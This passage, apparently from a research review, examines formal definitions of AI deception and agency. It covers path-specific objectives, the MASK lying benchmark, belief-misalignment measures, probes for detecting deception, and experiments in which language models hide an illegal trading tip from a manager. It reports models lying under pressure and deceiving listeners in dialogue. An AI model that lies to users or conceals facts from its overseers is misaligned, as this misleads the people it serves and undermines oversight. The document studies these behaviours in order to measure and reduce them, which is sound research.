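The other method, a path-specific objective, trains an agent as if its influence through a chosen causal path did not count, and involves no check for deception. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed it for parts of the world they call "delicate", meaning easy to harm deliberately and hard to write a reward for. For example, a recommendation system rewarded for each click can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Its designers could not easily say which tastes users ought to have, but they can remove the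 system's incentive to change them.

To score an action, the designer first chooses a default action and works out what would happen to the delicate variable after it. The score is the utility of the real action with the delicate variable held at that value:

score(a) = utility of doing a, with Z as it would have been under the default action

In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 unit because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into a river and take the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing therefore gains nothing, and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

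The method removes the agent's motive for changing something, but the agent may still change it. Farquhar and colleagues also trained simulated recommendation systems this way. Users' tastes still changed, though less than under ordinary training, and the systems lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted users' tastes, because the simulation assumed people grow more interested in whatever they see. Similarly, a chatbot with no incentive to mislead its customers might still mislead them by accident.

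### Honest agents in two small games

In the war game, Sahbane and colleagues applied the method by removing the arrow from the defender's action to the attacker's decision. The defender's only remaining incentive was to do what suited its type, so it learned the honest policy. Shielding led to the same policy.

In their second game, the signaller sees a number, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and sends one of these numbers to the target, who bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller usually gains only if the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Without any safeguard, the signaller learns to lie on those occasions, and the target's best strategy is still to believe every report.

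Path-specific training fails here because all of the signaller's utility depends on the target's bet. Once that dependence is removed, every policy gets the same score and the signaller learns nothing. Shielding blocks only lies, so the signaller learns to report the number truthfully.

Sahbane and colleagues reported only whether each agent deceived and whether its performance was optimal. The averages below are derived from the payoffs in the war game and, for the betting game, from the assumptions that a correct bet is worth 1 unit, the profitable wrong bet is worth 2, and an agent that has learned nothing reports at random.

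| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceives, 2.9 | Deceives, 1.1 |
| Path-specific objective | Honest, 2.8 | Does not deceive, 0.4 |
| Shielding | Honest, 2.8 | Honest, 1.0 |

The path-specific results did not require a definition of deception, because the designer only had to choose which arrow to remove. Shielding used the definition, but a much simpler rule would have given the same results. In the war game, the rule would reject any policy under which a weak defender defends or a strong one retreats. In the betting game, it would reject any policy that ever reports the wrong number.

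A different game could have distinguished the causal definition from the simple rule. Suppose both players know that the signaller always reports the next number up. Every report is literally false, but the target subtracts one and bets correctly. The simple rule would reject this harmless code, while the causal definition would allow it because the target has no false belief.

The program also depends on the policy that training starts from. If the first policy had been to always retreat, the check would have accepted the bluffing policy, because bluffing does not count as deceptive when that is the reference. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that shielding needs a safe initial policy, that anyone can solve these games by hand, and that checking every setting may be impractical in larger problems. The causal definition comes with a procedure for new cases, but so far only for very small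 ones.

### Lying under pressure

Language model researchers can't list every conversation a chatbot might have, so they usually adopt operational definitions, which specify how to measure something. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. The benchmark contains 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would help it do what is asked. Neutral prompts then ask about the same fact three times, with two further questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

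Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models trained with different amounts of computing power. Models trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Earlier tests had often treated accuracy as honesty, and would have suggested that larger models were more honest. The benchmark separated two concepts that people had confused, as Carnap did with confirmation, and led to a result that nobody could have deduced from the definitions.

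Some of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't count as lying, and larger models give consistent answers more often, so more of their answers can count as lies. The automatic labels also differed from human labels about one time in seven.

Ren and colleagues also connected lying with decision theory, but without using the causal definition. They used the models' choices between outcomes to estimate how much more utility each model assigned to honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, than to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a larger difference tended to lie less.

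Ren and colleagues' definition of lying mentions intent, but they didn't test for it. Instead, they tried to write examples in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers at Google DeepMind questioned whether this is enough. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an example in which it plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist would. The benchmark would count this answer as a lie, though Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

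A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept saying so even after they told it to stop role-playing. If it had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was mistaken but not lying.

Ren and colleagues addressed some of these doubts by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether its answers had been true, in a way meant to take it out of character. Its replies matched the researchers' labels 84 per cent of the time. But a model's later admission may not reveal its earlier state. Shkolnikov told two models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. Yet the text up to "DONE" was identical in every run, so the model's internal state was the same too and could not have held a different choice in each run. When Shkolnikov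 instead supplied a secret choice in the prompt, the models reported it almost every time.

### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

Another approach is to measure deception by its effect. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had language models talk to each other in four situations, such as a seller trying to interest a buyer in a house. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's errors before and after the conversation:

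belief misalignment = (total error after − total error before) ÷ number of the speaker's turns

Suppose a house has no garage, but the buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 that it has one. A remark by the seller that raises this probability to 0.9 scores 0.4, and one that lowers it to 0.1 scores −0.4. An older measure, deceptive regret, records only how far the belief moved, so it gives 0.4 in both cases.

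Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues compared these ratings with five automatic measures, all of which used language models as judges or listeners.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of remarks judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of remarks judged false | 0.609 |
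| Average rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

A formal definition of deception needs this kind of comparison with simpler measures. However, with 60 conversations, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the small lead over deceptive regret may be due to chance. The experiment also tests similarity to human judgement, and a measure that matches people's ratings may still predict poorly what a model will do next.

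Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models deceived in about 26 per cent of turns without being instructed to. Their average belief misalignment score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.41. The researchers then penalised belief misalignment in training. The score on the house-selling task fell from 0.49 for a standard model to 0.11, a reduction of 77.6 per cent, while the task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. But they measured the improvement with the same score they had penalised, so the result does not show whether people would find the retrained model less deceptive.

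Neither group of researchers used the causal definition to derive a prediction. Ren and colleagues measure belief but assume intention. Belief misalignment requires neither belief nor intention, so a seller who mistakenly thinks the house has a garage gets the same score as one who lies about it.

### Deception and error

Thormann argues against the philosophers Christian Tarsney and Leonard Dung that definitions based on behaviour cannot reliably separate deception from error. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener away from what she would believe if she had all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung's minimal definition requires that a system's behaviour cause false beliefs and occur because those beliefs serve the system's goals.

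In Thormann's counterexample, Mary's phone shows Tuesday on a Monday, and she tells her friend John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. John mocks her for not knowing what day it is, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. She has moved him away from the truth, and his false belief serves her goal of not looking foolish. Both definitions therefore count her as deceiving him, though she made an honest mistake. The same would be true of a language model that read false online claims that a seahorse emoji exists and cited them to convince a user.

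To exclude such cases, Thormann defines strategic deception by states inside the system. These states need not be beliefs and desires in the full human sense. They only have to guide behaviour together, as a thermostat's temperature reading and target setting do. Under this definition, a system strategically deceives someone if:

1. its behaviour causes that person to believe something false, or prevents them from learning the truth;
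2. it has a belief-like state that the statement in question is false;
3. a desire-like state for the person to be deceived, and a belief-like state that the behaviour will achieve this, together cause the behaviour.

A thermostat cannot deceive anyone because it has no states about what other people believe. Mary does not count as deceiving anyone either, because she believes that it is Tuesday.

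The causal definition by Ward and colleagues, however, also gives the right answer about Mary. She would not have told John to hurry if she had known it was Monday, so under that definition she believed what she told him. An engineer could run the same test on the language model by showing it the official list of emoji. Thormann's examples therefore count against definitions that ignore what the deceiver believes, but not against every definition that infers beliefs from behaviour. Thormann also argues that a skilled deceiver may behave exactly like an honest system, and this argument applies to the causal definition too.

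### From intentions to algorithms

If honest and deceptive systems can behave alike, a developer may need a detector that works on a model's internal activity. The usual proposal is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell honest examples from deceptive ones by the activity they produce. But a developer who defines deception by internal states still doesn't know where to look for it. The model contains numbers and operations on them, and she needs to know which of these amount to wanting a customer to believe something. A detector therefore depends on some link between descriptions of a system's intentions and descriptions of its algorithms.

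In the simplest case, the same pattern of activity would appear whenever a model deceives. Thormann cites two encouraging studies. Wannan Yang and colleagues found that when they told language models to lie, the models' final layers represented true statements much as they would otherwise represent false ones. Replacing this activity with activity from honest runs made the answers honest. Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained a probe that could identify what a character in a story believed. But a model that lies on instruction may have no goal of influencing anyone's beliefs, and representing a character's beliefs is different from having a goal of changing a user's.

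Deception may be a regularity in behaviour without a single internal cause. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* illustrates how this can happen with a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, yet the program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible moves. If deception is similar, a probe that detects one kind of lie may miss another.

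Thormann proposes an experiment in which researchers would use a probe to look for activity representing that a listener is acquiring a false belief. They would check whether this activity is present when a model finishes a deceptive answer. If suppressing it made the model worse at deceiving, this would suggest that the activity helps cause the deception. But the researchers would first need examples of answers labelled as deceptive by some other means. For now these labels come mostly from behaviour, including what models write when they reason step by step, so any doubts about the labels also apply to the probe.

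### The behavioural reply

Tarsney argues that a system able to talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Developers can also reduce some harms without settling what a model intends, for example by measuring how often a chatbot flatters its users and adjusting its training. Thormann accepts that the persuasive system is dangerous, but expects the internal definition to raise fewer false alarms, because a system that keeps track of its listeners' beliefs can adapt its deception to each of them. Researchers could test this prediction, though it concerns only which systems deceive most successfully.

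A second reply is that behaviour includes what a system would do in other circumstances. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. The paper recommends similar experiments on language models. It takes part of its wording for strategic deception from Ward and colleagues, but does not use their causal definition to decide what an experiment should show.

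Shkolnikov ran an experiment of this kind in 2026 on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading agent that had bought shares after an illegal tip, and its manager asked whether it had received inside information. The manager already knew about the tip in one condition but not in the other. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured each answer before it gave one, so as not to mistake a random choice of words for a preference.

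When the manager did not know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. A label based on the answer alone could not have predicted this difference. The 2022 definition of an incentive to deceive gives a reason to expect it, because an incentive to signal a fact disappears if the target can already observe that fact. But Shkolnikov started from a separate definition, and anyone could expect the same difference without the 2022 definition by reasoning that lying is pointless when the listener knows the truth. The effect also depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

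In another experiment, Shkolnikov told the models that their objective was to maximise returns. If they were hiding the tip for profit, this instruction should have made them more honest when hiding it would forfeit the gains. But it made both models more likely to favour hiding the tip in that case, Gemma by 3 points and Qwen by 4. When hiding the tip protected the gains, the increases were 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. The result is only weak evidence against explaining the behaviour by the stated goal, because checks suggested that the models had not properly understood the payoffs.

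### A fair comparison

To show that the causal definition predicts better than a plain one, researchers would need systems that score the same under the plain definition. Suppose two chatbots each contradict their own beliefs in 40 per cent of sales conversations, so the plain definition gives them the same score for lying. An engineer tells each chatbot that the customer has already paid. The first stops making false claims, and the second continues. Under the behavioural version of intention, the first chatbot's false claims were intended to make the sale and the second's were not.

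The engineer now moves both chatbots to a new shop, where customers buy more when they hear the truth. If the chatbots keep the same aims, the causal definition predicts that the first will become mostly honest and the second will not. The lying score gives no reason to expect a difference. If false claims fell to 5 per cent for the first chatbot and stayed at 40 per cent for the second, and many other pairs showed the same pattern, the causal definition would have predicted a difference that the lying score could not. If both stayed at 40 per cent, the causal definition would have added nothing.

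The engineer should also test a simpler score, such as how much more often each chatbot lies when it benefits from lying. Finding out what each chatbot intends took extra conversations, so a fair comparison would base the simpler score on just as many. If that score predicted behaviour in the new shop equally well, the definition would have helped to suggest a useful experiment, but its clauses about belief and intention would not have improved the prediction.

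## Agency as adaptation to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A chatbot that stops lying when its new customers prefer the truth has adapted in this way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers cared less about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

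Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted to determine by experiment which variables in a causal influence diagram should be marked as decisions and which as utilities. Whoever draws the diagram has to make these choices, usually without much justification. The causal definitions of intention and deception start from such a diagram, so a mistake in it carries over to them.

### Mechanism variables

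A system can adapt to new consequences only if it can find out about them. In the umbrella problem, the student keeps to her policy when the prankster secretly sets the forecast to rainy. If she learned that the forecast would be rainy every day, she would leave the umbrella at home.

To represent this difference, Kenton and colleagues pair each original, or object-level, variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The forecast's mechanism is the table of probabilities that links it to the weather, and the mechanism of the umbrella decision is the student's policy. The prankster intervenes on an object-level variable, whereas someone who permanently changes the table and lets the student find out intervenes on a mechanism.

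Users of causal models commonly assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption for agents. In their diagrams, an arrow from the forecast's mechanism to the student's policy means that she would change her policy if that mechanism changed. Arrows can also run from the consequences of an action back to the policy behind it, to represent acting for a reason.

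### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets 1 unit of utility if it reaches the cheese, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left.

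Suppose an experimenter knows only that there are three object-level variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Under the first algorithm, she takes each pair of variables, including mechanisms, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. To test a mechanism, she puts the mouse on the ice many times under the new conditions and records what it does after it has finished learning.

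She then checks why the mouse's policy responds to a mechanism. An arrow into the policy is *terminal* if it meets two conditions. First, the policy still responds when the variable at the other end of the arrow no longer affects anything else, which suggests that the variable matters for its own sake. Second, the policy stops responding when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, which shows that the mouse was adapting to the consequences of its choice.

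| Held fixed | Changed | Mouse's choice | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time | Chance that the cheese is on the right, from 0.9 to 0.1 | Switches from right to left | The policy responds to the cheese |
| The cheese is on the right 90% of the time | Chance of going the way it chose, from 0.75 to 0.25 | Switches from right to left | The policy responds to the ice |
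| The ice carries the mouse left or right at random | Chance that the cheese is on the right, from 0.9 to 0.1 | Stays the same | The cheese matters only if the choice has consequences |
| The mouse gets cheese half the time, wherever it is | Chance of going the way it chose, from 0.75 to 0.25 | Stays the same | Position matters only as a way to get cheese |

The arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal. It passes the first check automatically, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, and it passes the second because the mouse ignores the cheese when the ice moves it at random. The arrow from position is not terminal, because the mouse ignores the ice once its position has no effect on whether it eats.

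A second algorithm then labels the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the first variable is a utility and the second is a decision. The experimenter therefore labels getting the cheese as the utility, the mouse's choice as the decision, and position as neither. When there are several decisions, the algorithm assigns those connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

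A clockwork mouse that always turned right would also get the cheese 70 per cent of the time. But it would keep turning right in every experiment, so the algorithm would find no agent.

Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. Every agent must choose an optimal policy after each change to a mechanism, and must always break ties in the same way. Otherwise the mouse might switch sides when both choices were equally good, and the experimenter would mistake this for adaptation. The experimenter must also be able to set every mechanism as she likes. Each agent also needs its own utility, which its decisions can affect. The procedure merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share a utility, and it can overlook a player whose choice affects only someone else's utility.

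### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat switches on a heater when the room is too cold. Suppose an engineer alters the heater so it cools the room instead. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so under this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

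The definition also departs from ordinary usage. Roman Leventov, in a comment on a forum version of *Discovering Agents*, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to count a device together with its history as an agent. He suggested the word "consequentialist" instead. Carnap would have allowed the departure if it made the concept more fruitful, as it did with *piscis*.

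The treatment of frozen policies is harder to accept, because people mostly use AI models whose training has finished. Such a model can still adapt within a conversation. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues place language models on the highest of Dennett's four levels of agent, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. If we tell a frozen model that the heater now cools the room, it may well give different instructions. We could describe this as a new policy, which would make the model an agent, or as the same policy applied to a new input, which would not.

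Some researchers require more of an agent than adaptation. Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. A language model told to maximise returns may adapt its lies to that objective, but the prompt is enough to explain where it came from. Shkolnikov concluded that none of the trading experiments could show that the model had an objective of its own. Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, has suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that do not merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. People would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt says his thoughts on this are only half developed.

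### Misleading diagrams

Kenton and colleagues used their method to correct several diagrams that other researchers had drawn, or might plausibly draw. One shows actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives a reward of 3. The trained critic predicts these rewards correctly, so the actor goes right.

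In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of this system shows the critic as the only agent, with the accuracy of its predictions as its utility. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's prediction to its utility. By the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the system therefore has no incentive to control either, although it is obviously built to obtain reward.

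An experimenter can find the mistake by swapping the rewards, so that left earns 3 and right earns 1. If she holds the critic's predictions at 1 and 3, the actor still goes right. If she lets the critic learn again, it predicts 3 and 1, and the actor goes left. So the critic adapts to the world, and the actor adapts to the critic. She can check that the actor is also an agent by training it to prefer the lowest prediction, which will change its choice. The correct diagram therefore has two agents, and the path criterion does not apply because it covers only one. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic has one agent, and the criterion then gives the expected answer that the system has an incentive to control both the state and the reward.

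The other main correction affects Everitt's earlier work. To stop a recommendation system from manipulating its users, he and his colleagues had proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Their diagram had no path to the system's utility through the user's later opinions, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change them. But if the developers built the click predictor from data on past users, whose opinions had shifted in response to what they saw, a change in how people's opinions shift would change the predictor and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people. This might not happen if the developers built the predictor another way, but the original diagram would be the same in both cases.

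Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams reliably show incentives only when policies are the only mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms. The same caution seems to apply to using Ward and colleagues' theorem to rule out an intention by removing a path.

### Judging by behaviour or by internal states

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had proposed a definition that requires no interventions. An observer watches what a system does and compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of one half, spreads that over all the devices or agents under consideration, and applies Bayes' theorem:

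P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) ÷ [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

The method formalises Dennett's remark that a thermostat is about the simplest thing we can usefully describe as having a goal. Describing the thermostat as a device ("switch on when it is cold") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"), so it is a borderline case. By contrast, describing AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead, as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while describing its goal takes only a few words.

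Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. Running in circles for 25 steps favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. Going straight to a balloon favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one. A clumsy route of 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough, favoured the agent explanation by almost 100,000 to one, because simple reactions explained that route even less well. When the triangle moved at random, both explanations did badly, and the method gave a probability of 0.08 that it was an agent.

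Their formulas give a strange result for the mouse. Suppose it cannot see the cheese and goes right ten times in a row. If it is a device with an unknown chance of going right, the probability of this, averaged over all possible chances, is 1/11, the same as if it is an agent with an unknown rate of error. The probability that it is an agent therefore stays at 0.5, however long we watch. Kenton and colleagues had objected that a system with very few possible behaviours is so simple that naming a goal cannot shorten its description.

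The method does better if the mouse can see the cheese. Suppose the cheese appears ten times on each side and the mouse always heads for it. The device explanation needs a separate rule for each side, so it gives this behaviour a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The agent explanation needs only the goal of reaching the cheese, so it gives a probability of 1/21. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.85. But a clockwork mouse with a sensor that steers it towards cheese would also score 0.85, and it would keep steering the same way if the ice started carrying it backwards. This is the other objection by Kenton and colleagues, that the method uses only what a system actually did and so can misclassify a lucky device as an agent.

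The answer also depends on which goals the observer considers. If a clockwork mouse turned right in all 20 trials and the observer considered cheese the only possible goal, the probability that the mouse was an agent would be about 0.00003. If the observer also considered the goal of reaching the right-hand square, and thought the two goals equally likely, the probability would be 0.74.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a system's internal states instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only indirect evidence about the state of the world. The paper considers machines that update an internal state after each input and act based on that state. An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state and must satisfy two conditions. When an input changes the internal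 state, the belief must change as Bayes' theorem requires, and the machine must always take the best action for its current belief, given some reward.

Suppose a mouse cannot see the cheese but can smell it, and the smell comes from the correct side 80 per cent of the time. The mouse's brain stores a number that starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after one smell from the right and to 0.94 after a second. The mouse goes right whenever the number is above 0.5. We can interpret the number as the mouse's belief that the cheese is on the right, because Bayes' theorem gives the same values. The belief does not have to be true, so the interpretation would still work if someone had removed the cheese and left only the smell.

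Biehl and Virgo's definition can be too strict, because it requires Bayes' theorem to hold exactly, and a real mouse's brain probably follows it only approximately. The definition can also be too lenient, because any machine without randomness has some interpretation that meets both conditions. Even for a thermostat, we can suppose that the hidden state of the world is always a copy of the machine's own internal state, that the machine is certain of this, and that it gets a reward for doing whatever it does. Rohin Shah had used a similar trick to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, so they would not have to call the thermostat by itself an agent. But they give no rule for excluding contrived interpretations.

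The table compares the three definitions when the mouse can see the cheese and the observer considers no other goal.

| System | Kenton and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues, after 20 trials | Biehl and Virgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living mouse that learns to cope with changes in the ice | Agent | 0.85 | Depends on its brain states |
| Clockwork mouse that always turns right | Not an agent | 0.00003 | Agent, under a contrived interpretation |
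| Clockwork mouse that steers towards cheese | Not an agent | 0.85 | Agent, under some interpretation |
| The steering mouse and a toymaker who would redesign it | Agent | 0.85 for the toy | Ignores the toymaker |

The three definitions disagree most about the steering mouse, and which one to use depends on what we want to know. We can treat the toy as wanting cheese if we only need to predict what it does on ordinary ice, but we shouldn't if we plan to change the ice.

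### Labels and thresholds

The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* have exact steps, but the experimenter has to choose the variables and decide which of them are mechanisms. Ryan Carey raised this problem in a comment on zac_kenton's summary of the paper, also called *Discovering Agents* (2022). He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions had objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show that identifying agents is hard than to explain how to do it.

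Everitt replied that repetition often separates object-level variables from mechanisms. When the same situation recurs, the object-level variables are whatever varies between occasions, and the mechanisms are the rules that stay the same. He treated the reflex, like the thermostat, as the result of an agentic decision, in this case by evolution. His reply works for the mouse, but as Leventov pointed out, people can change their policy after a single event. An employee who sees a colleague dismissed for lying may stop lying that afternoon. Leventov also argued that a mechanism nobody can alter, or observe except through its effects, is a product of the modeller's imagination. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise modellers to know how to measure and set every variable, including mechanisms.

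The experiments could also take a lot of computation. zac_kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does, but the basic algorithm may have to test each pair under every combination of values of the other variables. Ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms form 380 ordered pairs. If each variable has two possible values, the other 18 can be set in 262,144 ways for each pair, which makes about 100 million cases in all. Many of these would require training the system again. Faster algorithms exist, but they require further assumptions.

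The definition only classifies a system as an agent or not. The mouse counts as an agent because it switches sides when the chance of cheese on the right falls below one half. The definition gives the same answer for a species that grows thicker fur over thousands of generations as for a person who puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. They list these among several dimensions of agency, but do not combine them into a single measure like maximum entropy goal-directedness.

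### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that measuring agency requires prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They use a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Each of these conditions requires a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of keeping it there. A policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself must change. Abel and colleagues cite *Discovering Agents* itself to show that the source of an action also depends on the reference frame.

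Kenton and colleagues used a thermometer to show that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds the thermometer from it, and its readings are either correct or not.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
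| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three descriptions are reasonable, since someone did choose the blueprint, and in doing so chose what kind of thermometer to make.

Frames do little harm if researchers can convert between them. The thermometer example suggests part of a conversion rule for agency. If a modeller leaves out the true decision, the decision label moves to a variable that the decision directly affects. If she leaves out the true utility, the utility label moves to one of the utility's direct causes.

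A full conversion rule would also have to specify when an agent disappears. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton had no result on this but expected that a coarser model would still show whether the system contained any agents, even if their number changed. Abel and colleagues claim that plausible choices of variables sometimes differ in whether they reveal an agent. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, when Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he can still walk around his garden.

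The definition therefore gives a definite answer only when the frame is specified. Suppose an engineer asks whether a chatbot's sales pitch would change if customers became less gullible. Her question specifies the action and the consequence, so the definition can answer it. But the statement "this model is not an agent" has no definite meaning until its author says which variables the model of the system includes and whether training counts as part of the system. A company free to choose the frame could make that statement about almost any frozen model.

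Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that agency is relative. They leave the exact definition of a frame to later work but suggest that researchers might choose frames for their predictive or explanatory power. The choice would then no longer be arbitrary, although different frames might still be best for predicting different things.

### Results and predictions

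The main theorem is not very informative on the first of the four tests, because it shows that the algorithms find agents that always adapt optimally, which is close to what the definition requires. The corrections to earlier diagrams are better evidence, because the researchers who drew those diagrams had not noticed the problem. Many machine learning methods assume that the mechanisms in a data set are independent, as when air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country. Kenton and colleagues use the definition to show that this assumption fails for an agent's policy and for the variables that matter to the agent, so these methods may go wrong on data about societies.

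The definition connects well to established theory. Under the paper's assumptions, a policy responds to a mechanism exactly when the diagram passes a test that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published in 2003 for finding which parts of a game matter to a player's best choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) used mechanism variables to distinguish several theories of rational choice. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved a theorem about what an agent that adapts well enough must have learned.

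The procedure for new cases remains mostly theoretical. The Causal Incentives Working Group, several of whose members co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, has published a list of its research up to 2024, and none of the descriptions mentions running the algorithm on a trained system. A search of other researchers' work found no such study either. Everitt would not consider this a failure. When Leventov reminded him that the paper referred to real systems and empirical data, he replied that an algorithm for listing all the agents in an environment was "not possible, at least not yet". He values the definition mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which helps researchers think clearly about agents even if nobody runs it.

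Without such experiments, there is no evidence that the definition predicts anything better than a simpler measure. The algorithm cannot provide this evidence because its input is the system's response to every possible intervention, which leaves nothing to predict. A researcher could give it only some of the responses. Suppose she has seen the mouse follow the cheese from one side to the other, but has never changed the ice. If she concludes that the mouse wants the cheese, she should expect it to turn left when the cheese is on the right and the ice usually carries it opposite to the way it turns. A simpler rule, that the mouse turns toward the side where the cheese usually is, predicts that it will turn right. Researchers could run the same kind of test on a trained network in a simulated grid, where they can change the ice as often as they like.

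## Theorems about what capable agents must have learned

Kenton and colleagues' definition requires an agent to adapt when the consequences of its actions change, but not to adapt well. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, adds a standard of performance. Its main theorem is that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If real systems met the theorem's assumptions, an engineer could infer what a system has learned from how well it copes with many changes.

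### Regret under interventions

Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret:

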